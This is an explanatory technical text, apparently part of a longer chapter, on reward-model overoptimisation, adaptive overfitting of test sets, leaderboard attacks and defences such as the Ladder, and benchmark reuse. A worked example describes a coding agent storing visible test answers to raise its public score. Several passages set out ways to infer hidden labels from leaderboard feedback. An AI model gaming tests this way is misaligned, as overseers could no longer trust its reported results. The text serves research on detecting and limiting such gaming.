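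Researchers usually plot results against d = √KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a reason for this choice. If the scores of the original model's answers have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method of optimisation can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). This limit is a straight line when plotted against d. If the tails are heavier, the average score can rise by more than this limit.

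### The gold-reward experiment

Finding the point where real quality peaks would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment on the subject, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised language models against the proxies and could get the gold score of any answer at almost no cost. The proxy score is the public score here, and the gold score is the private one.

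*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size is meant to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a confused sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score was −0.34, where zero is the average for the unoptimised model.

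Individual prompts behave erratically, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the initial improvement and β the strength of the later decline. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, so the fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But for best-of-n, they chose the formula using at most 1,000 samples (about 6 nats) and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

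### Working through the peak

For illustration, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| d | KL (nats) | Samples needed | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4.8 | 0 | 4.80 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 147 samples. It returns to its starting value at d = α/β = 4, which takes about 24 million. Overshooting the peak a little therefore loses little of the gain. A designer who drew 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose only about 5% of the possible gain, and hardly anyone could draw enough samples to lose all of it.

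The gap in this example is 0.2d + 0.25d². Gao and colleagues attribute the part proportional to d to regressional Goodhart, or selection for lucky errors. They attribute most of the d² part to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so there must be a second mechanism. But we can't identify it from the curve alone, because the rare exploit in the previous section also produced a peak followed by a decline, with no gradual change in the kind of answer.

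The fitted curve declines more gently for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, whatever the coefficients, while the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak.

### Why a KL budget does not transfer between methods

Gao and colleagues warn against assuming that reinforcement learning should also stop at 4 nats, because reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

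Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its KL divergence from that model grows roughly with log n. Reinforcement learning starts each update where the last one ended, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. For example, a shift towards British spelling increases it even if spelling affects neither reward model's score. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

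The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

Many systems subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from the original model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses this penalty partly to keep the language model within the range where the reward model is valid. In the gold-reward experiment, though, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it widened the gap between them without improving the best available trade-off between gold score and KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

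### Better proxies and fresh comparisons

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a weaker decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy appeared entirely as a smaller β.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference to the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons made none.

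In a comparison of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger model did not exploit the proxy faster. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both models' true scores peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

All these experiments kept the proxy fixed during optimisation. A developer can instead collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then raises the final gold score by

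β · d · log k

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter language model. The gap between proxy and gold scores tended to shrink from round to round, and gold scores improved most when each new proxy trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Gains diminished after the third round for most variants, and a small gap remained after the fourth in every variant. Runs that continued from an already over-optimised model often failed to recover, and the simple formula has no term for damage carried over in this way. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but left less room for improvement.

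### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the original model. With no separate proxy to exploit, DPO might be expected to avoid the problem.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to those in the dataset.

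With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under looser constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is correct.

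Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training moving probability to answers nobody has judged, which the comparison data doesn't prevent. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. This is true of a model that gives A and B half the probability each, but also of one that gives them none and always answers C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

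Training statistics gave little warning. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred had almost no relationship with the win rate.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In this part, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, not the public score as in the previous section, and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the designer allows. Their claim is that the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

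√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of log M and K limits the result, because more optimisation doesn't help without enough data to guide it, and the optimiser can't use more data if it isn't allowed to move far enough.

The theory starts from a simplified world. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The original model chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. For any method that then uses M comparisons and stays within budget K, the average gain Δ satisfies

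Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain once by the budget and once by the data.

For the budget, it uses a general inequality. The average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times a response's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. Under the original model the reward is normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

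Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The proof derives the second limit, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), by counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the rest, so choosing any other response yields only the average reward. The method can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM normal draws, and the limit grows as slowly as the expected maximum e(n) in the previous section.

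Aouad and colleagues construct a method that achieves gains of this order. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, it draws up to e^K of the relevant responses at random and returns the best, which keeps the divergence within K. The gain is at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Random mistakes in the labels change only the constant.

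If p = 0.01, the data limit is 3.6σ with 30,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so ten times the data raises the limit by about 17%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify raising K by 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so raising it by 2.3 nats means drawing ten times as many samples.

This advice is imprecise because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at 8.7 nats, but the lower bound, which is the guaranteed gain, stops rising at 2.0. The lower bound also contains √M where the upper bound contains M, which would justify only half as much extra budget for each tenfold increase in data. The theory supports a budget that grows with the logarithm of the data but does not determine how fast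 it should grow.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores and approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning without training the language model.

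For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n, the fits were:

| Peak gain assumed to grow with | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

These figures clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish between the first two rows. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) plotted against log M is almost a straight line, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. The larger proxies provide some evidence for the square root, since √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M with error-free labels.

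The fits of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract apply only to error-free labels. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%. With this noise, log M fitted slightly better than the square root of log M for the smallest proxy. The researchers suggest that noisy data may need more comparisons before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

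The experiments also differ from the theory, in which a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. Every test prompt in the experiments was new, so the proxies had to generalise from other prompts, an ability that the parameter p represents only crudely. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores for all four prompts that the researchers examined had a longer tail on the low side. The formula may well describe how peak scores grow, but a good fit doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. And the fits concern the height of the peak, whereas the advice about K depends on where the peak occurs.

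### What an upper bound says about decline

Aouad and colleagues' upper bound on the gain stays constant once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). This does not imply that more optimisation does harm, because the bound allows the gold score to stay at that level forever as well as to collapse.

The proof by Aouad and colleagues includes a proxy that never causes a decline. It scores each response by its posterior mean, the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. For this proxy, the expected gold gain equals the expected proxy gain, whatever the optimiser does. A larger budget can't lower the best achievable proxy score, so it can't lower the gold score either. This is another form of Smith and Winkler's correction. A response with no evidence in its favour gets an average score, so optimisation does not favour it. Ordinary reward models lack this guarantee and may give very high scores to some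 answers that the data do not cover. Their warning that too large a budget risks over-optimisation therefore depends on measurements of real proxies and does not follow from their theorem.

A bound that itself falls does imply an eventual decline. Mroueh derives one by assuming that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL, at some rate δ. In simplified form, treating the divergence from optimising the proxy as equal to the divergence from optimising the gold reward, the limit is

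gold gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) − δ·KL = d(σ√2 − δd)

This has the same shape as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues. Once d passes σ√2/δ, the result must be worse than the starting point. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Mroueh assumes that the overestimation grows and cites the findings of Gao and colleagues to support this. The derivation shows that such errors are enough to cause a decline, but it doesn't explain why reward models make them.

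### The judge is also a model

The "true" reward in these experiments is the output of another model, called the gold model, and it can be a poor measure of answer quality. In the sponge riddle, the winner among 30,000 samples was a rambling answer about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". The longer search therefore raised the gold score, though most people who know the riddle would prefer "A sponge".

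Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people want, such as when a labeller picks an answer that only appears right. The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. This is a particular concern in the original experiment, where both models came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, but they have not yet tested their formula with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy. GPT-4's verdicts in the study by Rafailov and colleagues have the same weakness.

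*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides some evidence from human judges. People compared reference summaries with summaries from models optimised to different degrees against an early reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, their preferences fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the correlation between its scores and their preferences turned negative. So the rise and fall is not just an artefact of using a model as the judge. But the amount of optimisation that gives the best gold-model score may be too much or too little for human readers.

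## Why can many small steps mislead more than one large draw?

Best-of-n generates each candidate from scratch, so a flaw in one does not affect the next. An iterative search keeps its highest-scoring candidate and edits it, which lets it build a database that no single attempt would produce but also lets flaws accumulate.

Suppose an agent could pass five of the visible database tests by storing their answers, and each edit it proposes has an independent 1% chance of storing each answer. A single edit has a one in ten billion chance of storing all five. A loop that keeps every edit that raises the score can collect the answers one at a time, so it has all five after about 230 proposals on average. The same arithmetic applies to five real improvements, which is why iteration is useful.

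An exploit also tends to stay once the search has kept it. If the agent replaces a stored answer with working code, the visible test still passes but the public score doesn't rise, so a search that accepts only improvements rejects the repair. The exploit disappears only if the edit that removes it gains points somewhere else, and later edits may come to depend on it before then.

Choosing the best program from one large draw also keeps the winner fairly close to what the agent normally writes. A program can win only if it is among the n programs drawn, so selection makes it at most n times as likely as before. If the agent writes some strange kind of program once in a million attempts, the best of 200 will be of that kind in at most one search in 5,000. A search could instead use the same 200 scorings for 20 rounds, keeping the best of 10 edits in each. Each round can make a particular edit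 up to 10 times as likely, so a particular sequence of 20 edits can become up to 10^20 times as likely, a limit so high that it rules out almost nothing.

The loop can therefore reach extremal Goodhart, where programs are unlike any the designer used to check the score, much sooner than a single draw can.

### When honest improvements run out

Suppose the first honest edit to the database adds 10 points to both the public and private scores, and each later one adds 20% less than the one before. At every step the agent can instead add an exploit, which is always worth 3 public points and no private ones. A greedy search takes whichever edit raises the public score more.

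The first six honest edits add 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3 points. A seventh would add only 2.6, so from then on the search takes nothing but exploits:

| After step | Latest edit | Public gain | Private gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 3 | honest | 24.4 | 24.4 | 0 |
| 6 | honest | 36.9 | 36.9 | 0 |
| 7 | exploit | 39.9 | 36.9 | 3 |
| 10 | exploit | 48.9 | 36.9 | 12 |
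| 20 | exploit | 78.9 | 36.9 | 42 |

The exploits were available from the start, but the search chose honest work through step 6 because it raised the score more. The agent's tendency to cheat did not increase between steps 6 and 7. An audit of the first six steps would therefore find nothing wrong.

By step 20, the public score has risen about 79 points and the private score about 37. A search limited to honest edits would have gained 49 private points by then. The private score stalls rather than falls here because the exploits don't lower it. If each exploit also lowered the private score by 1 point, the search would make the same choices, but the private gain would drop from 36.9 points to 22.9.

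By contrast, in one large draw of 20 single edits, all made to the original program, the best edit is a real improvement worth 10 points on both scores, with no gap between them. The loop produces a much more misleading score, but its database also improves nearly four times as much.

The gap between public and private scores depends heavily on the supply of exploits. If the value of exploits also shrinks by 20% with each use, the search takes an exploit at step 7, returns to real improvements at step 8 and alternates after that. By step 20 the public score has gained 59 points and the private score 47, a gap of only 12. Storing answers is somewhat like this, since a test suite has a limited number of them. A trick that speeds up a benchmark by skipping more and more of the work may keep raising the score until there is no work left to skip.

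### Learning the test from its scores

The exploits in that example raise the score reliably. A search can also accumulate luck, which requires no exploit and no intention to cheat.

Start with candidates that somebody fixed before drawing the test items. For k such candidates and n items, the chance that any public score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

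ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

The margin is of order √(log k/n) for k candidates and n items, so it grows very slowly with the number of candidates. With 10,000 items, it is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 3.0 for a million.

The calculation no longer holds when earlier scores on the same items influence later candidates. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), describes this adaptive reuse as a closed feedback loop between the developer and the test set. In the worst case, the error is then of order √(k/n), so it grows with √k instead of √(log k).

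*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with labels that nobody can predict. For example, coin flips could determine the correct answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items. No method would then be right more than half the time, on average, on fresh items. A competitor could submit 1,000 random answer sheets and receive an exact score for each.

The scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.24 standard deviations above average. So the best single sheet scores about 51.6%.

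The competitor can do much better by combining the sheets. The competitor keeps every sheet that scored above 50% and reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.7% becomes 50.3%. The sheets now agree with the hidden answers on about 50.4% of items on average. The competitor then submits the majority vote of the 1,000 sheets on each item, which scores about 60%.

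Voting turns an edge of 0.4 points into one of 10 because the edge is present in every sheet. On a typical item, the correct answer is expected to lead by about 8 votes out of 1,000, and random variation in that lead has a standard deviation of about 32. The expected lead is thus a quarter of a standard deviation, and a normally distributed quantity with that average is positive 60% of the time. In general, the public score is about

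Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For 10,000 items:

| Scorings (k) | Best single sheet | Combined sheet | Either sheet on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The reversal comes from the code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). Blum and Hardt's original rule throws away the sheets that scored below half, which would give about 57% here. In their experiment, the public score, based on 4,000 labels, became strongly biased, while the score on 8,000 independent labels stayed close to chance. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), the reversal method reached about 80% on 1,000 labels within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% that the formula gives.

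The competitor could have written all 1,000 random sheets in advance, because only the last submission depends on earlier scores. One decision based on 1,000 exact scores is therefore enough to create a gap of 10 points, without a long chain of clever decisions.

Hardt and Recht also show that the damage can't be much worse than this. Their proof treats the search as a tree. If the search follows a fixed rule, its next candidate depends only on the scores so far. Each score on n yes-or-no items can take n + 1 values, so k rounds can lead to at most about (n + 1)^k different candidates. That whole collection exists before anyone draws the test items, so the calculation for fixed candidates applies to it. Replacing log k with k · log(n + 1) gives an error of order

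√(k · log(n + 1)/n)

This matches the demonstration except for the factor log(n + 1). It is useless as a guarantee for a long search, since it gives 68 percentage points for 1,000 scorings of 10,000 items.

Few developers deliberately try to work out a test's answers from its scores, and heavily reused benchmarks have mostly stayed far more reliable than the worst case would suggest. But a coding agent may receive more information than this analysis assumes. If the competitor could see which items were wrong, they could learn every hidden answer by submitting a single sheet with "yes" for every item. The agent in the database example sees its results item by item in this way.

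### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a scoring rule, called the Ladder, that limits what the search can learn. The designer chooses a step size η (the Greek letter eta) and shows the search only one number, the best score so far. For each new candidate, the Ladder does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the hidden items without revealing it.
2. If that score exceeds the displayed number by more than η, it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result.
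3. Otherwise, it leaves the old number on display.

With a step of 1 point and a displayed best of 70%, a candidate that scores 70.8% leaves the display unchanged, so the search gets the same feedback as it would from a candidate that scores 55%. A candidate that scores 71.4% moves the display to 71%.

The guarantee concerns the *leaderboard error*, the largest difference at any point in the run between the displayed number and the true score of the best candidate so far. The true score here is the expected score on fresh items from the same source. With a suitable step size, the leaderboard error is very likely to be at most of order

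(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

however the search chooses its candidates.

The proof bounds how much information the search could have obtained. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the display can rise only about 1/η times. A record of the rounds in which it rose, and the new numbers, is enough to reconstruct every result the search received. With 1,000 candidates and a step of 10 points, this record takes at most about 180 bits, whereas exact scores on 10,000 items could carry up to about 13,300 bits over the same run. Fewer possible histories mean fewer possible candidates, and the calculation for fixed candidates then gives an error of roughly √(log k/(ηn)). A smaller step makes the display more precise but reveals more information. The two sources of error balance when η is about √(log k/(ηn)). Then η³ is about log k/n, which is where the cube root comes from.

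The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 items and 1,000 scorings, the expression is about 12 percentage points before any constant factor, which is more than the 10 points the random-label trick gained. The guarantee is more useful in longer searches, because at 10,000 scorings the expression is still only 12.3 points, while the trick gains 29. By Zheng's rough calculation, a display accurate to 10 points needs about 1,000 items, but one accurate to 1 point needs about a million.

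In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder performed much better than its guarantee. They attacked it with a version of the random-label trick that combined only record-setting guesses. The displayed score stayed within the range expected from the best of k random guesses. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so the number of records grows only about as fast as log k, which leaves the attacker with few guesses to combine.

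Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and also Thomas Steinke and Ullman, had found that under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen candidates. The Ladder avoids this limit because it has to be accurate only about the best candidate. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a more general approach and presents the Ladder as a variant that is more accurate for leaderboards. In the general approach, the analyst reaches the hidden data only through a differentially private algorithm, meaning one whose output barely depends on any single data point.

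The attack experiment used a version of the Ladder with no fixed step. It accepts a candidate if its improvement over the current best exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two. Blum and Hardt also ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the machine learning contest website Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. Honest competitors therefore seem to lose little.

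Zheng found a way to beat this version with very small changes. The attacker submits a sheet that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps one 1 with one 0 at a time. If both answers become correct, the score rises by 2/n. Because the two sheets differ on only two items, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.4/n, so the improvement counts as significant. The attacker keeps the swap and tries another. A fixed step would have blocked each of these gains. Iterative search is particularly exposed to this weakness because its candidates usually differ from the current best by a small edit.

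### Many accounts and other ways around it

The guarantee assumes that everyone who receives feedback is looking at the same display. Suppose instead that the Ladder keeps a separate best score for each account and one competitor controls M accounts. Zheng's version of the bound then becomes of order

(M · log k/n)^(1/3)

Using eight accounts doubles the bound on the error. Actual errors may not get this large, but Zheng points to an extreme case where the protection disappears. The first submission from any account always receives a score, so a competitor who opens a new account for every submission sees all the scores, as on an ordinary leaderboard, and the random-label trick works again.

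A competitor can work out the hidden answers from an exact ranking even when the scores are hidden. In another of Zheng's attacks, the competitor submits a random sheet from account A and then, from account B, the same sheet with one answer changed. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that item. By alternating between the two accounts, the competitor can work out every answer. The Ladder's rounding prevents this by giving nearly equal candidates the same score.

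In an automated search, parallel runs have the same effect as multiple accounts. If 20 agents each have their own displayed best score and read one another's notes, they learn far more about the test than the limit guaranteed for a single run. The designer can avoid this by keeping one displayed best score for all of them.

Even with a single account, the Ladder can leak more than Blum and Hardt's attack revealed. Hardt describes an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items. The attacker deliberately gets these wrong at first, then corrects a few at a time, so that new guesses about the difficult items keep crossing the threshold and receiving scores. In simulations, adding random noise with standard deviation 3/√n to the feedback mostly neutralised this attack. Hardt's randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, improves the dependence on test size from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

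None of these rules fixes a test that measures the wrong thing. If an exploit works on every query of the tested kind, it raises the true score as the theorem defines it, so the Ladder correctly reports it as progress.

### Following a proxy that points slightly the wrong way

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study that remaining problem without sampling luck. Their agent moves between states and chooses an action in each one by a rule called its *policy*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward, whether the true reward R₀ or the proxy reward R₁, is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. The angle θ between the two directions measures how far the proxy and the true reward disagree.

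Frequencies can't be negative and must fit how the environment works, so the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. An optimiser that starts inside this shape moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then has to turn and move along it.

A small example shows why the turn matters. An agent divides its time between idling, careful work and hasty work. The true reward is 3 for careful work and 0 for the other two. The proxy gives 2 for careful work, 3 for hasty work and 0 for idling. The agent begins by choosing at random and then changes its time shares in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

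| Point on the path | Idle | Careful | Hasty | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| No idle time left | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 1.20 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0 |

At first, the agent replaces idling with both kinds of work, mostly hasty, and the true reward rises. Once there is no idle time left, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing careful work with hasty work. The proxy and its angle to the true reward, about 79°, stay the same throughout. The agent has used up the changes that improved both the proxy and the true reward, much as the greedy search used up its honest edits.

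If the angle θ is below 90° and the agent starts inside the shape, the first stretch always raises the true reward. A later turn can lower it, but only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the side. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Later turns therefore yield less proxy reward for the same change in behaviour and are more likely to reduce the true reward.

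The path can also turn many times, and the true reward may not fall until after several turns. An agent may have no safe first stretch if it starts on a side of the shape, for instance because earlier training has ruled out some actions.

### What the stopping rule has to know

The proof suggests a rule for stopping in time. The designer stops as soon as

(proxy gain)/(distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

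where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, after removing any part that can't affect which policy is better. When the gain falls below this level, at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy would get worse if the agent continued.

In the example, ‖R₁‖ is 2.16. The gain per unit of movement is also 2.16 on the first stretch and drops to 0.71 after the turn. With the correct angle of 79°, the threshold is 2.12, so the rule stops the agent exactly when idle time runs out, where the true reward peaks at 1.20. A designer who believed that the angle was at most 15° would get a threshold of 0.56, and the rule would let the agent continue to the end, where the true reward is zero.

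Overestimating the angle is safer but can lose reward. If the proxy were exactly right and the designer assumed 79°, the rule would stop at a reward of 2.60 when 3.00 was available.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the reversal happens in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results, counting every drop, however small. This shows that a reversal can happen without a specially constructed proxy, but it doesn't estimate how often reversals happen in real systems, where rewards aren't drawn at random.

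The stopping rule prevented a reversal in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops early because it allows for every possible true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

The tests also favoured the rule, because the researchers had constructed both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. A designer who has only the proxy can't do that. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from an expensive but trustworthy measure such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule.

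## Why have heavily reused benchmarks often stayed informative?

In the worst case from the previous section, 10,000 exact scorings of a 10,000-item test produce a public score of 79% from answers that are no better than guesses. Machine learning researchers have reused some test sets for about a decade, choosing each new model based on earlier scores on the same items. If anything close to the worst case had happened, much of the apparent progress on those tests would not be real. Several groups have checked, and their findings are mostly reassuring.

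### New test sets for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled images that models must sort into ten categories (CIFAR-10) or a thousand (ImageNet). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested models from a decade of research on these new sets.

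Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
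| ImageNet | best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A designer who chose a model by its old ImageNet score would have gotten one of the best, but would have overestimated its accuracy by about 11 points.

Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

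A drop in accuracy from the old test to the new one can have three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning models to the old test items, a distribution gap if the new images are harder, and sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for about 1 point at most. The other two parts can't be separated for a single model, but a series of models provides some evidence. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if adaptation had caused the drops, gains on the old test would have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

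Those slopes make the later models look more robust than they are, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Going from 97% to 98% removes a third of a model's errors, while going from 85% to 86% removes only a fifteenth. Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model of accuracy that allows for this, Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is again the normal probability. A harder test lowers skill − difficulty by the same amount for every classifier. On this scale, seven representative CIFAR-10 models lose between 0.42 and 0.48, with no trend from the worst to the best. A slightly harder test would produce this nearly uniform drop.

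Recht and colleagues point out that adaptation could also explain a uniform fall in scores if it affected every model about equally, and their data can't rule this out.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" gives suggestive but incomplete evidence that its new images are harder. It describes three test sets drawn from one pool of candidate images, after several labellers had judged whether each image showed its category. Compared with the original test, models scored about 2 points higher on the images that labellers chose most often, 3 points lower on a middle set, and 12 points lower on a set that matched the original's rate of agreement. All three sets had correct labels, so details of labelling can clearly shift accuracy by as much as the observed drops. But average agreement was 73% on the matched set and 71% on the original images. By this measure the matched set should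 have been slightly easier, so the measure doesn't explain why models did so much worse on it.

### Kaggle's hidden half

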